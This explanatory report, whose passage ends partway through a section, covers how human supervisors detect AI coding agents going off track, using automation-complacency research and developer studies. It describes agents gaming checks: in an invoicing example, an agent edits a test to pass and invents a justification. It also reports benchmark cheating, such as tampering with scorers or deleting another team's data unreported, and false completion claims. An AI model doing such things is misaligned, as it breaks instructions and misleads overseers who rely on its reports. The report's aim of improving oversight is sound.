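# What skills human supervisors need to notice when an AI agent has gone off track

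## What it means to supervise an agent and to notice that it has gone off track

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands, to reach a goal set by a person. Most current agents run on a large language model. The agent's supervisor is the person who delegates the task and answers for the result. An agent is off track when it is no longer doing what the supervisor asked or intended, and part of the supervisor's job is to notice this during the work or after it. Off-track agents often report no problem, and the supervisor then depends on cues, which are observable signs that raise a suspicion.

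Most of the direct evidence on this skill comes from software development, where agents leave detailed records of their work. There is little direct evidence on how far the findings apply to agents that book travel or draft contracts.

### Between two messages

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 experienced developers, describes how a coding agent, once given a request, can plan its own approach, explore the project's source files, run commands and change many files at once. The agent works in a loop. The model receives the request along with other background text and produces an action, such as a search for every place the program uses a certain function. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and produces the next action.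 The loop ends when the model writes a closing message, when it reaches a limit, or when the supervisor interrupts. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before it stops or someone stops it. A turn can contain two actions or several hundred, and since each action builds on earlier results, a wrong assumption near the start can affect all the rest.

The supervisor can observe this activity in several ways. The agent's messages are the easiest to read but the least independent evidence, because the model that did the work also wrote them. If the model made a mistaken assumption, its message tends to state it as fact. The trace is a long record of the agent's actions and stated reasoning. It is good evidence of the actions, because the scaffold logs which commands ran and what they returned, but the reasoning is again the model's own text.

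Most developers look at the changed files, which standard tools display line by line. The display shows exactly what changed in those files, but it omits anything the agent did elsewhere, such as deleting data on a shared server. Automated tests, where a project has them, give a clear pass or fail, but only for behaviour that somebody thought to test, and an agent with permission to edit files can often edit the tests too. Elapsed time is ambiguous, because twenty minutes without output may mean that the agent is working on a hard problem or that it is stuck on an easy one.

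### Three cues in one session

Suppose an invoicing program fails a test because it computes a total of 104.16 instead of the correct 104.17. The developer asks an agent to find and fix the cause without changing the test files. The agent changes how the program rounds totals and runs the tests, but the total is still 104.16. It tries a different rounding function, then moves the same arithmetic into a helper function, and gets 104.16 both times. After nine such attempts, it changes the expected total in the test file to 104.16, and the test passes. In its closing message, the agent reports that the payment provider cuts off fractions of a cent, that the program now follows the provider's rule, and that all tests pass. Nothing in the trace shows that it looked up the rule.

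The nine attempts are **circling**, which means repeating the same or equivalent attempts without progress. The word "equivalent" matters because the edits differ on the surface, and a quick glance at the trace shows a busy agent. Repeated failure alone is not enough to establish circling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide to measurements by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes the typical multi-hour task as something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Sound work of that kind also produces one failed test after another. But in the invoicing case, the failure never changes, and none of the later attempts rules anything out.

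Editing the test file is an example of **not listening**, which means continuing against an explicit instruction or correction. The term refers only to the agent's behaviour, not its attention. This is the easiest of the three cues to check, because the supervisor can compare a written instruction with the list of changed files. If the developer had only assumed that the agent would leave the tests alone, the agent would be just as far off track, but the supervisor would have no broken instruction to point to.

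The agent's explanation of the payment provider's rule is **confident improvisation**, which means presenting a guess, an invented fact or unfinished work as settled, even if the guess might be right. To catch it, the supervisor has to ask where the agent could have learned the rule and notice that the trace shows no source. Someone who knows the provider's real rule would spot the problem in seconds. Someone who doesn't may find the explanation satisfying and keep a program that still computes the wrong amount but now passes its tests. The remaining error is a silent defect, an error in finished work that looks correct and triggers no visible failure.

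### Sheridan's five stages and four separate abilities

Engineers faced an earlier form of this problem with aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Thomas Sheridan's framework of human supervisory control, which Park and colleagues use as their starting point, divides the supervisor's work into five stages.

- **Plan.** The supervisor comes to understand the process and what the system can do, then settles the goals, constraints and overall strategy.
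- **Teach.** The supervisor turns the plan into instructions.
- **Monitor.** The supervisor observes the running system and judges whether it is progressing as intended.
- **Intervene.** The supervisor revises the instructions or takes more direct control.
- **Learn.** After a satisfactory finish, the supervisor reflects on key events and earlier decisions.

Two loops connect the stages. In the shorter loop, the supervisor intervenes and then returns to teaching by revising the instructions, which can happen many times within a task. The longer loop goes from intervening to learning, and then to planning the next task.

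Sheridan's five stages fit agents imperfectly. He had in mind mostly systems that executed people's goals or instructions, whereas a coding agent chooses much of its own method, so Park and colleagues rework the stages into seven. An autopilot's drift can be measured against a set altitude, but the invoicing agent departed from an intention that the developer had only partly written down. The quality of monitoring therefore depends heavily on what happened during planning and teaching.

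Monitoring and intervening also involve four abilities, any of which can fail on its own. *Noticing* is suspecting that something is wrong. *Diagnosing* is working out what it is. In the invoicing case, the supervisor might find that the missing cent comes from a tax calculation in another module, not from rounding. *Deciding to stop* means judging whether interrupting the agent would do more harm than letting it continue. Letting it continue is sometimes right, because an agent that has failed three times may succeed on the fourth attempt. *Correcting* is getting the work back on course with a clearer instruction, a fresh start or a repair by hand.

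A developer might notice the fourth 104.16 and guess the reason correctly, but still let the agent run because stopping feels like losing progress. Another might stop it at once but only tell it to try again, which doesn't correct the mistake. Both end up with the same bad invoice, so someone who sees only the invoice can't tell which ability was missing. Practice in writing instructions could well make people better at correcting an agent without making them quicker to notice that it has gone off track.

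### Why watching every step is impractical

Watching everything an agent does works for a two-minute edit, but agents now take on much longer jobs. METR tracks this growth with the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

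A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working at five times human speed would need a little over five hours for a task that takes a person 27 hours. A supervisor following each action would have to watch for that whole time and judge specialist work five times as fast as a specialist produces it.

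A model is by definition as likely to fail as to succeed on tasks at its time horizon, but the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about a different task of the same length.

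The 27-hour figure is imprecise. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that human completion times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put the November figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours of expert work makes a very long trace.

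Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks, and agents do worse on it. Faisal relays a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that the horizon on real tasks at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. The stricter success rate explains some of the gap from 27 hours, but Naam's figures are also far below METR's own trend at 80%. If Naam is roughly right, people can start jobs that keep an agent busy for hours, but the agent is dependable on ordinary work only for minutes. This makes it more important for supervisors to notice when an agent has gone off track, though watching it continuously is still not a workable way to do so.

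METR takes about 1,000 runs to test one model, and an agent may have cheated in any of them. It flags suspicious runs with language models, with keyword searches and by hand, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs. A supervisor who skims a trace and reads closely only when something looks odd does the same thing less formally. How well this works depends on how good the flagging is.

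### Hits, false alarms and the share of bad runs

Flagging can go wrong in two directions, so scoring it takes two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad runs that a supervisor flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good runs that the supervisor flags by mistake. A high H proves little on its own, because someone who flags every run has a perfect one. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity:

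d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula assumes that every run arouses some suspicion, that bad runs arouse more on average, and that the supervisor flags any run that raises suspicion above a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad runs, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A supervisor who flags runs at random has H equal to F, so d′ is zero.

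A supervisor with H = 0.60 and F = 0.05 has a d′ of about 1.90, since z(0.60) is about 0.253 and z(0.05) is about −1.645. If the same person becomes more suspicious and lowers the threshold until H reaches 0.90, while d′ stays the same, F rises to about 0.27. The supervisor now catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones, and is no better at telling them apart. Telling people to be more sceptical may only lower their threshold in this way.

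Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on something else as well, namely how many runs are bad to begin with. Published rates for this vary enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs. The highest, 62.8%, belongs to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. If p is the share of bad runs, the share of alarms that are right is pH / (pH + (1 − p)F). For the supervisor with H = 0.60 and F = 0.05, a thousand runs of each model would come out like this:

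| Per 1,000 runs | 62.8% of runs bad | 0.8% of runs bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 628 | 8 |
| Hits | 377 | 5 |
| Misses | 251 | 3 |
| False alarms | 19 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 95% | about 9% |
| Share of unflagged runs that are bad | about 42% | about 0.3% |

The supervisor is equally skilled in both columns. For the model that cheats most, almost every alarm is right, but 42% of unflagged runs are still bad. For the model that cheats least, about ten alarms in eleven are false, though unflagged runs are nearly always fine. To make half of those alarms right while still catching 60% of the bad runs, the supervisor would have to cut F from 5% to about 0.5%, which requires a d′ of about 2.84.

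These rates don't show how often agents' runs go bad in an office, because Gray Swan's scenarios are safety tests, even if their tasks look like everyday work. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and the confidence intervals are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for which Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The benchmark also counts only cheating, such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB item that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent that repeated itself for an hour without progress and then admitted defeat would be off track in the sense used here, but would not count as cheating under the benchmark's description.

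Whatever the exact rates, as agents improve and bad runs become rarer, a larger share of alarms will be false for a supervisor whose skill stays the same. If 0.8% of runs are bad, there are 124 good runs for every bad one. The supervisor then has an understandable reason to look less often, and may develop automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant.

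## Why people stop checking reliable machines

Psychologists began to measure automation complacency in the early 1990s, with aircraft in mind. They wanted to know whether the person in charge of a machine notices when it fails after working acceptably for a long time, which is close to the question facing a supervisor of AI agents.

### The 1993 flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 people, who completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the full version, participants simulated steering by keeping a drifting marker on target by hand, managed the fuel supply, and watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. A computer routine handled most malfunctions, but participants had to notice and respond to any it missed.

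The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it caught. For some participants it stayed either high or low throughout, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were much worse at detecting the routine's failures. The usually quoted figures are about 33% of failures detected under constant reliability and about 82% under variable reliability.

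The constant condition included people whose routine performed poorly the whole time, so consistent performance seems to have mattered as well as good performance. One plausible explanation is that people settle on an estimate of a routine's reliability and stop updating it unless that reliability keeps changing. Indramani Singh, one of the 1993 researchers, later used the same kind of simulation with 120 non-pilots. In that experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh found more complacency under constant high reliability, which suggests that the level of reliability matters too.

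When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, and half an hour with a dependable machine did not by itself make people miss them. Detection got worse when monitoring competed with other work. Steering and fuel management need constant input, and neglect shows at once because the marker drifts or a tank runs low. A glance at an automated gauge, however, nearly always shows that nothing is wrong. People with limited attention move it to the tasks where it visibly helps and leave what remains for the automated one.

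### Bainbridge's ironies

The 1993 experiment measured only whether people noticed a failure. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already argued that automation also undermines what the person has to do after noticing one. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

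Her argument starts from how designers divide the work. They automate the parts they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when something abnormal happens. Taking over requires three things:

- **Manual skill.** An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may have become a novice again.
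- **Knowledge of how the process behaves.** People build this knowledge by using it and finding out whether they were right. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that.
- **A picture of the current state.** Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such picture.

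Operators gain all three by running the process, which automation stops them from doing. They are then least prepared when they have to take over, which is also when the work is hardest, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of that time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training, which she called perhaps the final irony.

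If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a person asked to check its decisions can't do so in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is also unclear what standard the person should apply. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The invoicing agent similarly removed the one visible sign of the error when it changed the expected total so that its test would pass.

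*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that reasons from other people's studies and does not measure how fast skill decays. Parts of its argument also fit software poorly. Programming requires little like the manual skill of steadying a chemical process, and an agent is usually easy to pause. Bainbridge treated processes that are simple and cheap to shut down as the easy case, and an aircraft in flight as the hard one. The other two losses apply more directly, because a developer who has not written or read a module does not know its current state, no matter how long the agent is paused.

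### Attention, bias and expertise

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output over other available evidence. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, as when a developer overlooks a deleted file because the agent's summary left it out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a developer adopts a rounding rule that the agent invented.

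Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one, as in the 1993 experiment. They argued that automation bias, which researchers had tended to treat as a flaw in decision-making, also depends partly on attention. A person may never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, or may look at it without taking it in. For example, Bainbridge noted that operators who were made to log instrument readings, a classic way to keep them alert, could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

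On this account, expertise offers limited protection. The review found complacency in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Experts may show these effects less strongly than beginners, and an expert who looks at the right evidence will still understand more of it. But knowing the subject well does not free up attention that is busy elsewhere, so an expert can still fail to look.

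### Long watches and rare targets

People who had only one task did well in the 1993 sessions, but those lasted 30 minutes. Over longer or duller watches, people notice less even without competing work, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the classic demonstration, Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer step around a blank clock face and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge relied on Mackworth's work when she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

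More recent estimates of how long people can monitor before their performance declines are shorter. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding studies in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes. It also reports effect sizes (partial eta squared) that often exceed 0.70, and interprets them as showing that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. This somewhat overstates the effect of time on task, because partial eta squared excludes variation explained by other factors, including stable differences between people in many of these designs.

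Sharpe and colleagues suspect that attention has a biological limit that motivation and training can't raise much, though they grant that the evidence is inconclusive. They also acknowledge research in which experienced operators compensate by using their knowledge of the situation, so attention declines less outside the laboratory. Drowsiness is probably not the main cause of the decline. People find vigilance tasks demanding and stressful, which suggests that sustained watching uses up a limited resource.

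How often targets appear has a separate effect on the errors people make. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes labelling experiments that varied the share of items that were targets. As targets became rarer, people missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items, and the false-alarm rate passed 50% when they made up 90%.

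Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it did not help in those two cases, because a majority vote can increase errors when each person misses the target more than half the time. If nine people each independently miss a target 45% of the time, the majority misses it about 38% of the time, but if they each miss it 55% of the time, the majority misses it about 62% of the time. Adding reviewers who have all become used to good results can therefore lead to more missed targets.

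A shift in the supervisor's threshold for flagging a run would make misses rise and false alarms fall. Suppose a supervisor has the d′ of 1.90 from the earlier example and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half of all runs are bad, the best threshold misses 17% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 17% of the good ones. If only 10% are bad, the best threshold misses 58% of the bad runs and wrongly flags under 2% of the good ones. That makes about 74 mistakes per thousand runs, compared with 171 if the supervisor keeps the old threshold. So even a careful supervisor who counts every mistake equally should miss more than half of the bad runs when they are this rare. The best threshold is lower if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, and if it does nine times as much harm, the old threshold is best again.

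### Is it reasonable to look away?

That calculation supports an old complaint about the word "complacency". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the system's design. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them and lists many other meanings that writers have given the term, from boredom and contentment to overconfidence. Singh and colleagues, for example, define it as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. By that definition, anyone who misses a failure is complacent, even someone who divided their attention as well as possible.

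The definition used here, checking less than a system's failures warrant, avoids this problem but requires a standard for how much checking is warranted. A simple model gives one. Suppose an agent goes off track λ times per hour of work, each hour off track costs c minutes of repair, and each check takes k minutes. If the supervisor checks every T hours, a problem runs for T/2 hours on average before discovery. The cost per hour is then

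k/T + λcT/2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2k / λc).

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, each hour off track takes 16 minutes to repair, and the agent goes off track once every four hours. The supervisor spends the least total time on checks and repairs by checking every hour. If the agent goes off track only once every 400 hours, the best interval rises to ten hours, and a failure will run for five hours on average before anyone sees it. Checking every hour would then take about five times as much total time, though someone reading the incident report might call the supervisor complacent for waiting ten hours.

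Checking a reliable agent less often can still be a mistake, depending on the harm its errors do. In the model, if an hour off track does a hundred times more harm, the best interval between checks for the more reliable agent falls from ten hours back to one. If errors build on one another, so that the second hour off track does more harm than the first, the interval should be shorter than the formula gives. And if the harm is immediate and permanent, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, later checks can't prevent it, so the supervisor has to approve the action beforehand or make it impossible.

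The 1993 task differs from this model in that a missed malfunction passes, so a late look finds nothing. In a simple version of that situation, each look has the same small chance of catching something. If a look is worth the effort, the participant should look often enough to catch every malfunction, and if not, they should never look. Greater reliability then makes no difference until looking is no longer worth the effort. This may explain a result in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004), which assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a similar simulation. The best strategy there was the same at every level of reliability.

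Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to existing data. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have under the model, so the rational-attention defence doesn't fully apply to them. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson took as evidence against complacency, because complacency should grow as trust builds. The objection therefore succeeds against inferring complacency from missed failures alone, but it is weaker as a claim that people divide their attention well.

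Telling people to be more vigilant makes sense if they are being careless, but if they are sensibly checking less because checks take time and effort, it makes more sense to make checks quicker and easier, for instance with a short list of everything the agent changed outside the project. In the model, when a check takes a quarter of the time, the best interval between checks is half as long.

### From gauges to agents

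*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, cites both the 1993 experiment and the 2010 review. Overseeing an agent most resembles the simulator task in that people have other work to do at the same time, the condition that produced complacency in the simulator. People delegate to an agent largely so that they can do that other work. Sharpe and colleagues argue more broadly that AI tools turn a person who used to look for problems into one who watches for exceptions, the role that suits human attention worst. They expect people to disengage further as these systems become more reliable. That prediction comes from older research on monitoring, since their review does not include experiments with language-model agents.

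*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a form of inattention that the flight simulation lacked. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, and users who approve request after request stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider condition, in which agents act faster than people can review, "oversight saturation", and warns that it can persist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. An approval prompt has an advantage over a gauge because the work stops until somebody answers. But if the answer is almost always yes, the user is again searching for a rare target.

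The classic vigilance findings apply less well to supervising agents. Mackworth's observers watched a nearly empty display for a brief signal. An agent's trace is crowded, but it stays on record, so a supervisor can search it or return to earlier steps instead of watching continuously. The harder part is reading and interpreting so much material. Participants in the simulator knew what a malfunction looked like, but open-ended output often has no single correct answer to check against, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Unlike a gauge, an agent can also give a fluent explanation that does not match what drove its actions, or write a report that conceals a failure.

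In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues also extend Bainbridge's argument to agents, claiming that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The evidence for this claim is still limited. It includes developers' own reports and early results from people who used language models to write essays, but these do not show that supervisors of agents get worse at noticing errors over months of work.

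Uneven performance kept people checking in the simulator, but it may not have the same effect on people supervising AI agents. Participants in the simulator could see a malfunction if they looked at the gauge, so they could learn that the routine had become worse. Agents are also uneven in METR's data, even across tasks of similar length, but a supervisor can't learn this from failures that look like successes. If an agent fails on three tasks in ten and two of those failures look like successes, the supervisor sees nine good results and one bad one, and has reason to check a little less next time.

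## What experienced developers say they watch for

Experiments on automation suggest that people with other work to do check a dependable machine only occasionally. Developers who use agents professionally describe a similar habit. Few of them follow a whole run, and they rely on a handful of cues to decide when to look more closely.

### Little watching, much reviewing

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, draw on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 used agents daily. Their accounts fall into four forms of oversight:

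- **A priori control.** Before delegating, the developer sets limits, for instance with a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Co-planning.** The developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer splits the work into pieces small enough to test separately.
- **Real-time monitoring.** The developer follows the agent's actions or reasoning during the run and steps in when necessary.
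- **Post hoc review.** The developer checks and corrects the result afterwards.

The interviewees talked most about review. They rarely monitored agents in real time, and when they did, they mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this is related to the size of the tasks. On production software, developers usually delegated jobs that took an agent about a minute or less, which left little to watch. People whose agents run for hours may behave differently. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

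Park and colleagues observed their 19 developers, who each spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own project while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The resulting seven stages are Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach (giving corrective instructions), Manual Fix and Update Assets (revising the documents and rules that guide later tasks). The researchers had explained Sheridan's five stages before asking for the diagrams, and this may have shaped what the developers drew. Wait is better evidence of how they work, because Sheridan's framework has nothing like it. A developer in this stage leaves the agent running and turns to another agent, to other work or, in one case, to YouTube. Some read for a while, leave, and stop the agent if something looks badly wrong when they return. Developers who supervise this way need cues that are still visible when they come back.

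Park and colleagues also studied 102 threads from three developer forums on Reddit. In 30 of the threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned Review, 74 Wait and 73 Monitor. These counts measure what people write about, so they don't show that developers review five times as much as they monitor. People have little to post about an uneventful half hour of watching. The threads were also unusual, because the researchers had a language model tag passages about supervision in thousands of threads and kept the threads with the most tags. This favours long discussions among people with a lot to say.

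Developers in two other studies seem to have watched their agents much more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) observed 19 developers who used an agent on open-source projects they had previously worked on. They followed the agent live after 84% of their requests.

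The survey answer could mean anything from constant attention to an occasional glance. In the observed sessions, people had one task, a researcher was watching them, and most were using a tool for the first time. Their situation resembled the part of the 1993 flight simulation in which participants only had to monitor, and did it well. How much developers watch probably depends on what else they have to do.

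The survey percentages also need some caution. Wu and colleagues recruited people mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, without seeking a representative sample. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding 251 because people had finished implausibly fast. Nearly two-thirds of those who gave a country lived in the United States.

### Cues anyone can see

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on indirect cues during a run. Some grew suspicious when the run took unusually long or the conversation had gone through many turns. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. This is context drift, in which an agent follows its task less closely as a session grows longer.

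Elapsed time is a useful cue only to someone who knows how long the work should take. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several agents at once, typically three. These developers checked on an agent when, for example, a deployment that should take two or three minutes had passed ten. Kumar and colleagues observed one developer who saw that a test run was taking too long. While the agent was still waiting for the result, the developer realised, from experience with the project, that the tests were failing. The developer didn't interrupt the agent, and worked on the problem by hand until the agent found the failure.

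A long silence may also mean that the agent has asked a question. Besides delay, the developers in *ParallelPilot* named three signals that made them step in: a finished task, a request for clarification, and an error. They most often missed the requests and errors, which needed an immediate response. These signals are clear, but they appeared in a window nobody was looking at, and the developers would return to find the session stuck.

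A popular remedy is for agents to stop and ask. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026), a study of how much independence to give coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones. A check-in spares the supervisor from having to notice the problem, but it works only if the agent stops at the right moment and the supervisor sees that it has stopped.

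Kumar and colleagues found that developers interrupted the agent in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. Several described losing track of its edits or losing control. Longer responses also give people more time to interrupt, so the difference doesn't prove that developers were reacting to the number of actions.

Reddit users described warning signs that supervisors can see only by reading at least part of the trace. An agent might change the criteria for success midway or add work that was not in the plan. One user treated any unplanned work as a problem, even if it looked reasonable by itself. Another had seen agents make fix after fix based on their own earlier assumptions. A supervisor can find all these changes without knowing much about the subject by comparing the current work with the original request.

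### Cues that take experience

Other cues are visible only to someone who knows what good work looks like. Birgitta Böckeler, of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, has more than 20 years of programming experience. Her March 2025 memo, *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, lists occasions when she had to steer an agent. Current agents may make some of these mistakes less often, but the memo is unusually specific about the signs that revealed them.

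In one case, the agent was building a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. When the build failed, the agent attributed the failure to the processor type setting and changed it. The real cause was that the build had copied in a folder of third-party code prepared for the wrong type of processor. Böckeler had seen this problem many times and quickly redirected the agent. Someone who had never seen it would probably have thought the agent's change was sensible, because the error was about the processor.

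When a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit. Böckeler objected that it had not investigated why the build needed so much. Raising the limit removes the error but leaves the cause for a colleague to find later, without the context of the original change. During a move to new interface technology, an agent tried to convert every component at once. She would have converted one and connected it to the rest of the system first, to find out early whether the approach worked. Agents also wrote more code than she needed, including an elaborate component for displaying data and large amounts of redundant styling code.

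Böckeler sorts such mistakes by how far their effects reach. Code that doesn't work slows the developer down, but nearly everyone notices it. A poor fix disrupts the team within a few weeks. Code that works now but will be hard to change may cause no trouble for months, and her experience mattered most in catching this kind. Developers therefore get the slowest feedback on the errors that take the most expertise to notice, which makes it hard for less experienced developers to learn from them. She makes an exception for misunderstood requirements, which she thinks take attention to catch rather than special development experience.

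Her examples match the main reasons for intervening in the survey by Wu and colleagues. Developers had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they had asked for (51%). Fewer had stepped in because it was about to change a file it should leave alone (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

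These answers give developers' conclusions but little about how they reached them. A developer who stops an agent for taking an overcomplicated approach must first have seen something, perhaps a new file or a long explanation, and must have known a simpler way. The percentages also cover only problems that people noticed. If an agent misreads a requirement but produces a plausible result, its supervisor has no reason to intervene, and the mistake isn't counted.

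### How much a cue is worth

Every cue also appears in good runs. The table lists cues from these studies and the invoicing example, each with an innocent explanation and a quick check. No experiment has measured how well the checks work.

| Cue | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run takes much longer than expected | The agent is stuck or waiting for an answer | A slow build or a hard problem | Look for an open question, then see whether the last few results differ |
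| The session has gone through many turns | Context drift | The supervisor kept adding requests | Compare the latest change with the first instructions |
| The same error returns after different edits | Circling on a wrong diagnosis | Several faults produce the same message | Ask what each attempt ruled out, and confirm it in the trace |
| Files have changed that the request didn't mention | Scope has grown, or the agent is not listening | The fix really depends on them | Undo those changes and see what breaks |
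| A limit, a time-out or an expected test value has changed | The agent has hidden the symptom | The old value was wrong | Look for a measurement or a requirement that supports the new one |
| A new library or layer appears | An overcomplicated approach | The project has nothing suitable | Search the project for existing code that does the job |
| The criteria for success change during the run | The agent has swapped the task for an easier one | The original criteria contradicted each other | Reread the original request |
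| The agent states a cause without having looked anything up | Confident improvisation | The fact is common knowledge | Find a source, or run a test that would fail if the claim were false |
| The agent reports that everything is done | Unfinished work | The work is finished | Try a case that the tests don't cover |

A cue's usefulness depends on how much more often it appears in bad runs than in good ones. If one run in ten is bad, and half of the bad runs take unusually long compared with a tenth of the good ones, about 36% of the long runs are bad. That is enough reason to check a long run, but probably not to interrupt it.

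Now suppose files outside the request change in 40% of bad runs and 10% of good ones. If the two cues are independent, about 69% of the runs that show both are bad. The true figure is probably lower, because the cues are unlikely to be independent: a long run changes more files whether or not it is going well. Even so, two weak cues together can justify stopping an agent when neither would alone.

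A confident tone is almost useless as a sign that an agent is on track. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time, and sounded very confident when it was. A participant in *Sharp Tools* made a similar complaint. Tone can't help supervisors tell good runs from bad ones if the agent sounds equally sure in both. A claim that the work is complete is only slightly more useful, since 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often saw such claims when parts were missing or broken.

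### Four shortcuts in review

Developers do little monitoring, so they depend on review to catch problems the cues didn't reveal, but they can't review everything either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Each correction also creates more to review, because the agent may have changed something else while making it. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers use to cope.

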